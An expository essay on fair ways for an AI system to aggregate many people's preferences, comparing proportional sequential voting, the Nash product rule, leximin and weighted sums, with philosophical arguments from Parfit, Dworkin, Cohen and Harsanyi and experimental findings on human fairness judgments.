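A system that decides one case at a time, with different options in each, can't simply follow a fixed set of time shares. Voting on each case separately lets a lasting majority win every case. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters imagines annotators comparing a language model's answers when 60% of them dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the majority decides on each prompt, it decides against emojis every time. A proportional method would track how the same people fared on earlier prompts and favour emojis on about 40% of them.

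Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Dominik Peters give a precise version of this idea, which AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) explains. If a group of s out of n people can agree on an option in r of the decisions, the group has a claim to r × s/n of those decisions, rounded down.

In one example, five friends go out once a week for five weeks. Three of them always like the cinema, so they have a claim to three of the five outings. The other two agree on the amusement park in the first three weeks, which gives them a claim to 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 outings, or one after rounding down. Going to the cinema every week would leave those two with nothing. Two trips to the amusement park and three to the cinema would meet both claims.

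It isn't always possible to give every member of a group that many decisions they like. The weaker of two alternatives requires that that many decisions each please at least one member, who can be different each time. The stronger requires that at least one member likes that many decisions. If the friends go to the cinema, karaoke, pool, golf and bowling, three of the outings each please at least one of the three cinema fans, but no cinema fan likes more than two, so the plan meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one.

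The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a method in 1894 that meets the weaker standard without information about future decisions. At each step it favours options that are popular with people who have liked few of the earlier decisions. Proportional approval voting meets the stronger standard but requires everyone's preferences about all the decisions in advance.

Chandak, Goel and Peters tested such methods on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They trained one preference model per country and used the models' predictions as votes on a series of dilemmas. Proportional methods spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers, with only slightly lower average satisfaction. The single model behaved much like a majority vote.

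These methods adjust each decision in light of earlier ones. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) instead studies whether one fixed rule can be proportional over time. Each party assigns weights to the features of an item, and the rule ranks items by a weighted sum of those features. The usual approach is to average the parties' weights, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for donor hearts. If 60% of people want exactly the opposite weights to the other 40%, the average is a scaled-down version of the majority's weights, so the rule ranks every pair of items in the opposite order to the one the minority wants.

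Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean*, which treats each list of weights as a direction. It picks the direction with the smallest total of squared angles to the parties' own directions, weighting each by the party's share of the population. In the 60–40 example, a direction at x degrees from the majority's is 180 − x degrees from the minority's. The total,

0.6x² + 0.4(180 − x)²,

is smallest at x = 72. If items are spread evenly in every direction, the rule agrees with a party about a fraction 1 − angle/180 of all pairs. That is 60% for the majority and 40% for the minority. Baharav and colleagues prove that under this assumption the angular mean gives every party at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run, for any number of parties. No fixed linear rule can guarantee this within every small batch of items, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

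The guarantee counts all pairs equally, regardless of how much each one matters. In the 60–40 example, a direction 72 degrees from the majority's gives about three times as much weight to features neither group cares about as to features they disagree on. The minority gets its 40% largely because the irrelevant features often happen to favour the item it prefers.

On three real datasets, people's weights were so similar that every rule Baharav and colleagues tried was proportional. The angular mean did substantially better than the ordinary average only when the researchers selected people who disagreed more.

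### An equal share of the decision

Caiata and colleagues argue that parties should have an equal share of the decision, whatever satisfaction results. Their example is two children who both like the front seat of a car best, the back right seat second and the back left seat least. If one child always sits in the back right seat and the other alternates between the front and the back left, their average satisfaction may be similar, but only one of them ever sits in front.

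To state their rule precisely, let yᵢₖ be the time that party i gives to option k. A policy p is *procedurally fair* if there are such amounts for which

- each party's amounts add up to 1/n,
- yᵢₖ = 0 unless option k is one of party i's favourites, and
- for each option, the parties' amounts add up to pₖ.

This is random dictator with some freedom to choose among a party's favourites when several are tied, so it guarantees each party 1/n of its best attainable satisfaction. Caiata and colleagues make that choice by maximising the product of the parties' *decision shares*, the total time spent on each party's favourites. The earlier core proof also applies to decision shares, so no group could use its part of the time to increase one member's decision share without reducing another member's.

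Equal say can conflict with other aims, even in the three-person example. Equal say requires two thirds of the time for A and one third for B, while equal satisfaction requires an even split and the highest total requires all the time for A. Caiata and colleagues construct similar conflicts for any number of parties.

Caiata and colleagues also show that the Nash product rule may never choose a party's favourite. Suppose party 1 rates X at 1 and Y at 0.99, while party 2 rates X at 0 and Y at 1. The Nash product rule always chooses Y, so party 1 has no decision share. Equal say splits the time evenly between X and Y, which raises party 1's satisfaction from 0.99 to 0.995 and halves party 2's from 1 to 0.5. Under equal say, Alice and Bob give up the Thai food they both rate at 0.9 and get 0.5 each. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they consider representation valuable in itself.

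Across the 7,776 simulated groups, equal-say policies achieved an average of 97% of the highest possible total satisfaction and scored 0.98 for equality. The Nash product rule achieved almost 100% of that maximum with the same equality score, but gave the parties only 82% of their say. The equality scores barely distinguish the methods, since simply maximising total satisfaction scored 0.97.

A second test used 50 real voters' rankings of four options. The researchers scored each voter's first, second, third and fourth choices at 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1.

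| Policy | Share of their say that parties get | Equality score | Share of highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Nash product | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Highest total | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Only 38% of the voters had the option with the highest total as their first choice. Equal say produced a total about a tenth below the maximum, compared with 1% below for the Nash product rule. The result depends on the assumed ratings, because voters in the dataset didn't report how much more they liked their first choice than their second.

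### How little a proportional share can be

For a chatbot with a million users, a floor of 1/n guarantees each user only a millionth of what they could get from a system devoted to them alone. If every user wanted something different and the system could satisfy only one of them at a time, no procedure could guarantee all of them more. But a proportional share can be just as small even when every user could get much more.

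*Fair Division via the Cake-Cutting Share* (Bai, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of n parties who each want a different resource. Splitting every resource equally is proportional, but it gives each party only 1/n of what it wants when each could have all of it. Requiring Pareto optimality solves the problem in this case. The paper instead raises the guaranteed minimum by taking other parties' tastes into account. A party's *cake-cutting share* is the value to it of the best bundle it could take without any other party thinking the bundle worth more than an equal share of everything. In the example, that bundle includes the whole of the resource the party wants.

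The parties can't always all receive their cake-cutting shares. Bai and colleagues prove that some division always gives each party at least a fraction of its share on the order of 1/√n, and that no better guarantee is possible in general. A party's cake-cutting share also falls sharply if a second party wants the same resource, because the first can then take only a small part of it before the second values the first's bundle at more than an equal split. For such cases, Bai and colleagues suggest an *envy-free share*, the most a party could give itself in a division where nobody else preferred its bundle to their own. A second party with the same tastes would only halve this share.

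A proportional floor also allows large inequality above it. A person who likes every option has a satisfaction of 1 under any policy, even if everybody else gets only 1/n. When 99 people like only A and one likes only B, the Nash product rule gives the 99 people 0.99 each and the other person 0.01. Giving the lone person more would take away part of the 99 people's proportional claim as a group. But if the developer counted the two camps as the parties instead of the 100 people, the same rule would split the time evenly between A and B, giving the lone person 0.5.

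## Choosing between equal satisfaction and a guaranteed share

The three people share an AI system with options A, B and C. Two value only A, the third values only B, and under C the system does nothing. Different aims for the system lead to different policies.

| Aim | Policy | The two who value A | The one who values B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | All A | 1 each | 0 | 2 |
| Equal satisfaction, as high as possible | Half A, half B | 1/2 each | 1/2 | 3/2 |
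| Largest product (Nash) | Two thirds A, one third B | 2/3 each | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Equality and nothing else | All C is allowed | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

The equal split and the Nash policy both give everyone at least a third, so a proportional minimum doesn't help us choose between them. But the core requires giving the pair two thirds of the time. The Nash policy does this, while the equal split gives them only half.

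The Nash policy also depends on who counts as a party. If the developer counts the two people who value A as one party, both rules split the time evenly. A group could therefore gain time under the Nash product rule by registering the same person twice, but exact duplicates do not change the leximin policy.

The developer can count individual people, but moral views and cultures have no natural count. Utilitarianism, for example, could be listed once or as a dozen variants. Leximin is less vulnerable to someone padding the list with duplicates, but it counts a view held by one person as much as a view held by millions.

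### Four specialists and a generalist

The two rules can differ much more when each party receives its own goods. Following an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, suppose a firm has four AI systems and five departments. Four specialist departments can each use only one system, a different one for each department, while the fifth can use all four equally well. Each department's satisfaction is 1 if it gets everything it can use.

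If each specialist keeps a fraction z of its own system's time, the fifth department gets 1 − z of every system, and its satisfaction is 1 − z. The product of the five satisfactions, z⁴(1 − z), is largest at z = 4/5, while equal satisfaction requires z = 1/2.

| Rule | Each specialist | The fifth department | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3.4 |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

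Bogomolnaia and colleagues call the Nash division "tough on the flexible agent", who gets only a proportional share while everyone else gets four times as much. With 100 departments, the specialists would each get 0.99 and the generalist 0.01. Leximin would still give everyone 1/2.

The specialists can reply that they don't need the generalist. If every department starts with a fifth of each system, the specialists can trade the time they can't use. Each gets a fifth of its own system from each of the other three specialists, which brings its share to 4/5. The generalist still has a fifth of every system. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also argue that leximin gives the generalist too much, since it gets half of every system when an equal split would give it a fifth.

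Measured in hours, the generalist is no worse off than the specialists under the Nash product rule. Every department gets time equal to four fifths of one system, though the generalist's is spread over four systems. Under leximin, the generalist gets the equivalent of two whole systems, and each specialist gets half of one. The generalist scores only 1/5 under the Nash product rule because its scale treats having all four systems as full satisfaction. Whether that low score justifies a complaint depends on whether the generalist needs all four systems to do its job or could merely find a use for them.

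This conflict disappears if the four options belong to one shared policy. A party that likes all four is then fully satisfied whatever the system does, and both rules give each of the others a quarter of the time.

### Levelling down

A policy of doing nothing makes everyone equal by depriving them of whatever they might have had. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) examines the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On that view, a natural disaster that brought the better-off down to everyone else's level would be an improvement in one respect, even though it helped nobody. The same would be true of blinding everyone who can see in a world where some people are blind.

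According to this *levelling-down objection*, there would be nothing good about blinding people. Egalitarians can't answer it just by saying that they would never blind anyone. Most of them also care about how well off people are, so they can agree that blinding people would be wrong overall and still think it would be good in one way.

Some egalitarians accept the implication. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everybody is, but adds that equality isn't all that matters. People who agree with Temkin can still disagree about how much equality matters. Moderates, as Parfit calls them, always accept extra inequality that benefits some people and harms nobody. They prefer a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100. But they may prefer everyone at 100 to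 a world with half at 70 and half at 200, even though the unequal world has a higher average of 135. Strong egalitarians think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it harms nobody.

Other egalitarians object to how people treat one another, without claiming that unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. They can say that the worse-off have a claim to be raised up, but not to have others brought down. This avoids the objection but has a drawback. Parfit imagines a world where half the people are at 100 and half are at 200, and neither half knows the other exists. Nobody has wronged anybody, so this view gives no reason to prefer a world with everyone at 145.

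Parfit's *Priority View* does give a reason, which is that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not anybody else is better off. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a gain of 45 for the worse-off half can outweigh a loss of 55 for the better-off half, but taking something from the better-off without helping anyone is never an improvement.

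Temkin doubts that the levelling-down objection is a reason to switch to the Priority View. Drawing on an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson, he suggests that the objection appeals to the idea that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. The Priority View also conflicts with that idea, because it judges outcomes from an impersonal standpoint. Parfit finds the idea less plausible than the objection, which he thinks is strong but not decisive.

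The Nash product rule works like the Priority View. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. A small gain for a party with satisfaction U raises its logarithm in proportion to 1/U, so the same gain counts four times as much for a party at 1/5 as for a party at 4/5. When a specialist gives up an hour, it loses four times as much satisfaction as the generalist gains. At the Nash division, this larger loss is cancelled by the greater weight on the generalist's gain.

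Other weights give divisions in between. If gains counted in proportion to 1/U², the specialists would get 2/3 each and the generalist 1/3. Leximin is the extreme case, in which the worst-off party has absolute priority. It resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) illustrates the principle with surgeons' pay. If too few people would become surgeons without triple pay, the higher pay is justified because everyone, including the worst-off, benefits from having surgeons.

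The levelling-down objection therefore counts against equality on its own, but it isn't a reason to choose between leximin and the Nash product rule, since both rule out doing nothing when everyone could have more. That choice depends on how much others should give up for a small gain to the worst-off party. On Parfit's version of the Priority View, there is a limit, because large enough benefits to the better-off can outweigh smaller benefits to the worse-off.

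### Tastes that cost more to satisfy

Equal satisfaction requires giving more to people who are harder to satisfy. *What is Equality?* (Dworkin, 1981) defines equality of welfare as transferring resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) discusses Rawls's objection, which concerns two people with different tastes in food. One is happy with plain, cheap food, and the other is miserable without fine wine and unusual delicacies. Equal welfare would require giving the second person a higher income.

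Measuring both people's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the problem. Suppose £20 of food a week fully satisfies the first person and £100 fully satisfies the second. Up to those limits, each person's satisfaction rises in proportion to the money spent on them. They have £60 between them.

| Rule | First person gets | Second person gets | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | £10 | £50 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
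| Nash product | £20 | £40 | 1 and 2/5 |
| Equal money | £30 | £30 | 1 and 3/10 |

Under equal satisfaction, the person with modest tastes is left half satisfied so that the other can spend five times as much. Splitting the money equally leaves the first person with £10 they don't need for food. The Nash product rule gives that £10 to the second person. Rawls argues that people help to form their own tastes, so it is reasonable to expect them to bear the cost of those tastes.

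Cohen agrees that this defeats equality of welfare, but thinks that justice should still take welfare into account. Some people need twice the usual resources because they buy their food at an expensive London grocer and can't be bothered to walk to a street market. Others need twice as much because they depend on dialysis. Cohen thinks it would be exploitative to make other people pay for the first group's habits, but that the second group has a real claim to the extra resources. The philosopher Richard Arneson's *equality of opportunity for welfare* makes this distinction by ignoring shortfalls that result from people's own choices.

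Cohen wants to equalise access to resources as well as welfare. Suppose a cheerful man has paralysed legs. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without checking whether he was unhappy. Suppose he can also move his arms better than most people, but doing so causes severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Egalitarians would pay for the medicine too, even though his arms work well. He might not get the wheelchair under a rule based only on welfare, or the medicine under one based only on resources.

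Dworkin defends equality of resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his auction, in which shipwreck survivors use clamshells to bid for an island's resources until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle. Dworkin adds compensation for bad luck, based on the insurance people would have bought beforehand. The auction closely resembles a market in which everyone has the same budget. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that when goods are divisible and their values add up, such a market gives each person the same satisfaction as the Nash product rule would. In the five-department example, all four systems have the same price, and each department can buy four fifths of one system's time.

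The choice between leximin and the Nash product rule is therefore partly a choice between equal welfare and equal resources. The case for leximin is stronger if the generalist has to run all four systems for work the firm assigned to it, while the case for the Nash product rule is stronger if it has bigger ambitions. A developer who sees only ratings can't tell which is true, and the distinction can be hard to make even with more information. Cohen gives the example of grumpy people, who need more resources to become a little more cheerful and may or may not be to blame for their mood.

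People who grew up with little may learn to be content with little, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *adaptive preferences*. If the first person in the food example is content with £20 because they have always been poor, equal satisfaction gives them only £10, the smallest amount in the table.

Some people also enjoy discriminating against others. Cohen suggests that an egalitarian could equalise only inoffensive welfare. Guaranteed shares raise the same problem, because a party could use its share to harm people it dislikes. Both standards therefore need a separate decision about which wishes count.

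### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 offers a reason to maximise a weighted sum of satisfactions and reject both standards. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base an AI system's goals on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay starts from three assumptions:

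1. Each person, and the AI system, ranks gambles by their average rating, weighted by probability.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the system ranks them the same way.
3. There is at least one pair of options, C and D, for which everyone prefers C to D.

It follows that the system must maximise

c₁U₁ + c₂U₂ + … + cₙUₙ

for some fixed weights c₁ to cₙ.

To see why, suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but prefers C to D. One gamble gives C with a small probability ε and A otherwise, and another gives D with probability ε and B otherwise. Everyone prefers the first gamble, so the system must rank it higher. This is true however small ε is, so the system can't rank B above A. By the same argument with A and B swapped, it can't rank A above B either. The system's rating of an option can therefore depend only on people's ratings of it. Both the people and the system rate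 a gamble by averaging their ratings of its possible results, so the rule that turns people's ratings into the system's must preserve averages. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, does that.

According to the essay, an extra term for equality could make a system choose something that everyone opposes. Suppose Alice and Bob can each have a satisfaction of 0.4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. Both prefer the toss, since each expects 0.5. Suppose also that a system scores each final outcome as the average satisfaction minus half the gap between the two people. Either result of the toss scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the certain outcome scores 0.4, so the system rejects the toss.

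A system that multiplied Alice's and Bob's satisfactions after the toss would make the same mistake, because either result has a product of 0, while the certain outcome has a product of 0.16. If the system instead multiplies the satisfactions they expect before the toss, the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the system chooses it. Used this way, the Nash product rule respects unanimous preferences. Leximin also does when applied to expected satisfactions, because the toss raises the lower one from 0.4 to 0.5.

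Rules that work this way break the first assumption. A system that ranks gambles by their average rating can never rank a coin toss above both of its possible results, but the Nash product rule does, giving the toss 0.25 and each result 0. In the three-person example, a weighted sum can favour all A or all B. If the weights balance exactly, it rates every split of the time between A and B equally, so no weights make one particular split the single best policy.

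The essay defends the weighted sum on the grounds that people's own ratings can already include a dislike of ending up with nothing. Suppose each person's satisfaction is the square root of the time spent on their favourite option. The total in the three-person example is then 2√a + √(1 − a), which is largest when A gets four fifths of the time and B gets one fifth. This makes the sum less harsh on the third person, but their share depends on the shape of everyone's ratings and isn't guaranteed to be a third.

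A commenter on the essay describes two agents whose ratings allow no such compromise. One rates the future at 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and at 0 otherwise. The other applies the same rule to staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of winning. To leave neither worse off than if they fought, an AI system would have to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin, which would give each a 50% chance. But the toss can't score higher than both definite outcomes on a weighted sum of the agents' ratings.

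One reply in the discussion is to toss the coin first and then build a system that maximises the winner's ratings, so that the finished system satisfies Harsanyi's first assumption. The commenter accepts that this works technically, but points out that the two agents have to choose the lottery themselves and the system only carries out its result. Another participant is willing to leave such uncompromising agents worse off. A third notes that a promise that nobody will lose can also protect the wrong people, such as a kidnapper who benefits from keeping someone enslaved.

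A more general alternative is to maximise a weighted product,

U₁^w₁ × U₂^w₂ × … × Uₙ^wₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the Nash product rule. If Alice and Bob each value money in proportion to the amount, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 split £100 into £60 and £40. A weighted sum with those weights would give Alice the whole £100.

The weighted product has a drawback with one-off lotteries. Suppose the system tosses a coin and Alice wins. If it then recalculates the product without counting the chance Bob has already had, another toss scores higher than giving Alice her prize, so it will keep tossing. To avoid this, the system has to commit to the first result or keep a record of past chances. A system that makes many decisions can instead track how satisfied each party has been so far. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a good reason not to add an equality score to each outcome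 separately, but a weaker reason to abandon guaranteed shares over time.

### More to share, and reasons to lie

Leximin can leave someone worse off when there is more to share. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that this never happens under the Nash product rule when the parties divide goods. They show the difference with an example in which three people share goods a, b and c, and then somebody finds a fourth good, d.

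| | Good a | Good b | Good c | Good d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At first, each person takes their favourite good and has 3/5 of the total value they see. Alice has no use for the new good d, so the obvious response is to split it between Bob and Carol, as the Nash product rule does. This raises each of them from 3 points to 5. But the whole set is now worth 9 to Bob and Carol, so they each have 5/9 of the total, slightly less than Alice's 3/5. Leximin equalizes the shares by taking about 7% of good a from Alice. Everyone then has 33/59, or about 56%, and Alice has lost out because of a good she never wanted. Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that a rule like this gives someone a reason to sabotage the discovery of new goods.

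The advantage doesn't extend to shared policies. Suppose Alice rates Thai food at 1 and Mexican food at 0.6, and Bob has the opposite ratings. If they can only get Thai food, Alice's satisfaction is 1 and Bob's is 0.6. When a Mexican restaurant opens, both rules divide the meals equally between the two cuisines, and Alice drops to 0.8. Most people would consider that fair, so a rule isn't necessarily bad just because new options sometimes make people worse off.

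When three or more parties share at least two chores, no Pareto optimal rule can guarantee both that everyone gets a proportional share and that nobody is worse off when a chore is removed. An equal-budget market for chores can also have many solutions. Suppose four people each find a different one of four chores easiest and the other three much harder, while a fifth person finds all four equally hard. Bogomolnaia and colleagues' formula gives 15 market solutions. In some, the fifth person does half of one chore, while in another they do a fifth of each chore. The rule that equalises burdens always gives one answer, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider it more practical for chores.

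The example with good d also shows how to cheat leximin. If Alice claims that good a is worth only 2.5 to her, she appears to get 2.5/4.5 = 5/9 of her total value from having all of it, the same as Bob and Carol, so leximin lets her keep it. Claiming that goods b and c are worth 1.2 each would have the same result. Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare this to the familiar bargaining tactic of playing down what you get and exaggerating the value of what others get. Such small lies usually help the liar under leximin, so a party can benefit without knowing much about the others.

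Under the Nash product rule, Alice gains nothing by slightly exaggerating the value of goods she doesn't receive. Such lies are especially hard to detect, because nobody can watch how much she enjoys something she doesn't have. She may still gain by lying about goods she does receive, but whether she should overstate or understate their value depends on everybody's ratings. In one of Bogomolnaia and colleagues' examples, a person whose true value for a good is α does best to report √α, which is too high if α is below 1 and too low if α is above 1. These limits on profitable lying are an advantage when a system repeatedly hands out goods to people who can complain.

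### Dividing resources among value systems

The same choice arises on a much larger scale if groups with different moral views divide the resources of space. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other reachable galaxy, both can have a future close to the best they can imagine.

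Suppose 1% of all resources fully satisfies one view, while another view values resources in proportion to the amount. Dividing resources equally would be a poor choice, because the first view couldn't use most of its half and the second would be only half satisfied. Equal satisfaction and the Nash product rule both give the second view about 99%. But if a thousand views all value resources in proportion to the amount, and none places any value on the others' projects, both rules leave each view only a thousandth satisfied.

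Trade can raise everyone above that level when people want different things. One group might care most about nearby stars, while another is happy with distant ones. Two groups can also share the same resources in a way that pleases both. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both. Forethought expects much smaller gains when each group values resources in proportion to their amount and has one highly specific best use for them. Similar values can make compromise harder. Two people who value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

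How much each side gets may also depend on power. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100, each can expect 50 from fighting. They might instead agree to eliminate 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, which would be worth about 60 to each side. Tomasik argues that such bargains inevitably give more to the side more likely to win a fight. A side with a 5% chance of winning would then have no bargaining claim to half, even if a theory of fairness recommended an equal split.

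People with some values may not want a guaranteed share of resources. Tomasik considers an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half the available matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value that all of it would, so the agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything. Other people refuse to trade a sacred value for money, although they may be more willing to trade it for another sacred value.

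Threats could undo the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over some of his resources. Equal shares guarantee Bob a proportional minimum only if nothing Alice might do has negative value for him. If his own half of the resources is worth 0.5 to him and Alice's use of her half is worth −0.6, his total is −0.1, which is worse for him than if neither of them had any resources. Forethought warns that even a small number of threats, if carried out, could wipe out most of the value of the future on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. It is unsure whether groups could agree on a stable legal system to prevent this.

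There are also reasons to doubt that anyone will divide resources this way. One side could take everything in a war, and a small group that gained control earlier would have little need to bargain. Forethought notes that a majority could ban things that only a minority values. Even after a deal, groups in distant galaxies would struggle to check that others were keeping it. Tomasik estimates that a round of negotiation across our supercluster of galaxies would take 110 million years, and doubts that advanced AI systems could keep the same goals for billions of years.

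Some conflicts can't be settled by dividing something between the two sides. Two religions may each want a different building on the same holy site. Someone who thinks wild animals live mostly in misery won't be satisfied with a galaxy that has no wild animals if their neighbours fill another with them, because they would see that as a moral catastrophe wherever it happened.

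## What people and language models judge fair

The levelling-down objection and the case for helping the worst-off both rest on intuitions about examples. Experiments can show how widely people share those intuitions, which outcomes people accept, and what a language model does when told only to be fair, but not which standard is right. People may favour a rule because it is easy to apply, and a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority. Developers still have reason to care about the results, because people are unlikely to keep accepting a system whose decisions they find unfair.

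### Bargaining against the clock

In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) had 204 people bargain over goods in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. The researchers gave each person a different list of values for the goods and paid them according to the value of what they got. Pairs had ten minutes to divide four indivisible goods, and groups of three had twelve minutes to divide three goods and a small sum of money. Participants exchanged proposals and messages by computer. If a pair or group ran out of time, its members got nothing for that round.

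| Property of the agreed division | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 85% | 92% |
| Smallest possible gap between best-off and worst-off | 70% | 70% |
| Envy-free | 51% | 31% |

The middle row is as close to equal satisfaction as indivisible goods allow. The 31% is an overestimate, because it includes divisions that used money to reduce envy but didn't remove it.

One division often has several of these properties, so the percentages alone don't show which one people were aiming for. Some of the games for pairs separated equality from envy-freeness. In one, the pair could choose a division that gave them 46 and 47 points, but the first person would then prefer the second person's goods, which were worth 60 points to the first. They could also choose an envy-free division that gave them 55 and 38 points. Across three games like this, 62 of the 70 pairs that reached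 agreement chose the nearly equal division and 4 chose the envy-free one. In three similar games, the nearly equal division was also envy-free, and 66 of 70 pairs chose it, so envy made only a small difference.

Some pairs gave up a lot for equality. In another game, both people could have 45 points, or one could have 46 and the other 75. The second division is better for both, yet 22 of the 43 pairs that agreed chose 45 each and 19 chose 46 and 75. Parfit's moderate egalitarians would always choose the second division, since the extra inequality harms nobody. But the pairs were bargaining for their own money, and the person offered 46 may have resented the other's 75. Some pairs may also have missed the better division among the many possible ones.

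How strongly people prefer equality also depends on the information they have. Herreiner and Puppe (2010), in *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, found that people rejected improvements to preserve equality much less often when they knew only how each person ranked the bundles, not how many points each bundle was worth to them. Even people who rejected an equal split used it as a benchmark. Whether they chose a Pareto optimal division depended on whether it made everyone at least as well off as the equal split.

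### Dividing goods for other people

Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave 267 economics and law students a questionnaire with up to ten imaginary problems about dividing goods. In most of them, the students acted as impartial arbiters, so that self-interest would not affect their answers. Each recipient's values for all the goods added up to 100, and the students could throw goods away. The simplest problem had two recipients and three goods.

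| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 49 | 46 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 47 | 48 | 5 |

About 70% of the students gave A to person 1 and B to person 2, and threw C away, which left the two with 49 and 48. Another 23% also gave C to person 2, which left them with 49 and 53. No division gives both people their proportional share of 50, and most students let both fall slightly short when they could have raised one above it.

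Equality may not have been the reason. Throwing C away also removes envy, and Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge that they can't tell from the answers which motive applied. Most students who explained their choices described a procedure, usually giving each person the good that person valued most. Following that procedure would have left C over.

In a problem with three people and four goods, the students could give each person 45 or give them 48, 60 and 52, which left everyone better off. A third of the students chose 45 each and 28% chose the improvement. In a larger problem, where the alternative to 45 each was 52, 48 and 51, half chose the improvement and 9% chose 45 each. The students were more willing to give up gains that went mostly to one person than gains that were spread more evenly.

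Students also avoided leaving anyone with much less than the others. In the four-good problem, the division with the greatest total gave the three people 48, 20 and 97, which left one person well below a third of what they wanted, and only 8% of students chose it.

These figures depend on who answers. In another problem, two divisions tied as the most popular. One gave everyone 45, and the other was Pareto optimal and envy-free. Among students who chose one of these two, 68% of the law students chose the envy-free division, compared with 46% of the economics students.

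### One decision that affects everyone

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, studied decisions made for several people, with AI assistants in mind. Participants decided which drink a manager should serve to two guests, after seeing how much each guest would enjoy each of four options. In one example, four rules each lead to a different drink.

| Drink | Less satisfied guest | More satisfied guest | Rule that picks it |
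|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | Smallest gap |
| Second | 5 | 8 | Best for the worst-off |
| Third | 4 | 11 | Greatest total |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | Highest satisfaction for any one guest |

The researchers used a statistical model to infer from many such choices how much weight participants gave each rule. Helping the worst-off guest as much as possible explained the choices best. The greatest total also explained them fairly well, and the smallest gap did so less well. Participants gave somewhat more weight to the total when the researchers told them that they were players in the task themselves. In tasks with several steps, participants tried to do the best for the worst-off guest over the whole task rather than judging each step in isolation.

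The weaker support for equality here doesn't necessarily contradict the Bonn results. Gates and colleagues asked what a manager should do, not what would be fair, and they point out that the word "fair" tends to make people think of equality. Their examples also separate two aims that often coincide. The first drink has the smallest gap, but the second is better for both guests.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the greatest total with the Nash product rule. Participants imagined a health department choosing between three proposals, each with different benefits for three groups of equal size. The benefits were measured in years of life, days of waiting, travel time or money. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars.

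| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum, while proposal three has the highest product. The study had four versions, each with 102 participants and different charts alongside the numbers. When the highest sum and the highest product belonged to different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the highest product as the best compromise. Moore and colleagues put the same questions to the language model GPT-4 and found that its judgments differed from people's in important ways.

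Leximin and equal satisfaction also pick proposal three in this scenario, so choosing it is better evidence against the sum than for the product in particular. The sum and the product also usually agree. When the researchers generated every scenario with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, the two rules picked different proposals in only 162 of 19,657. With random benefits between 1 and 101, they disagreed in about 17% of scenarios.

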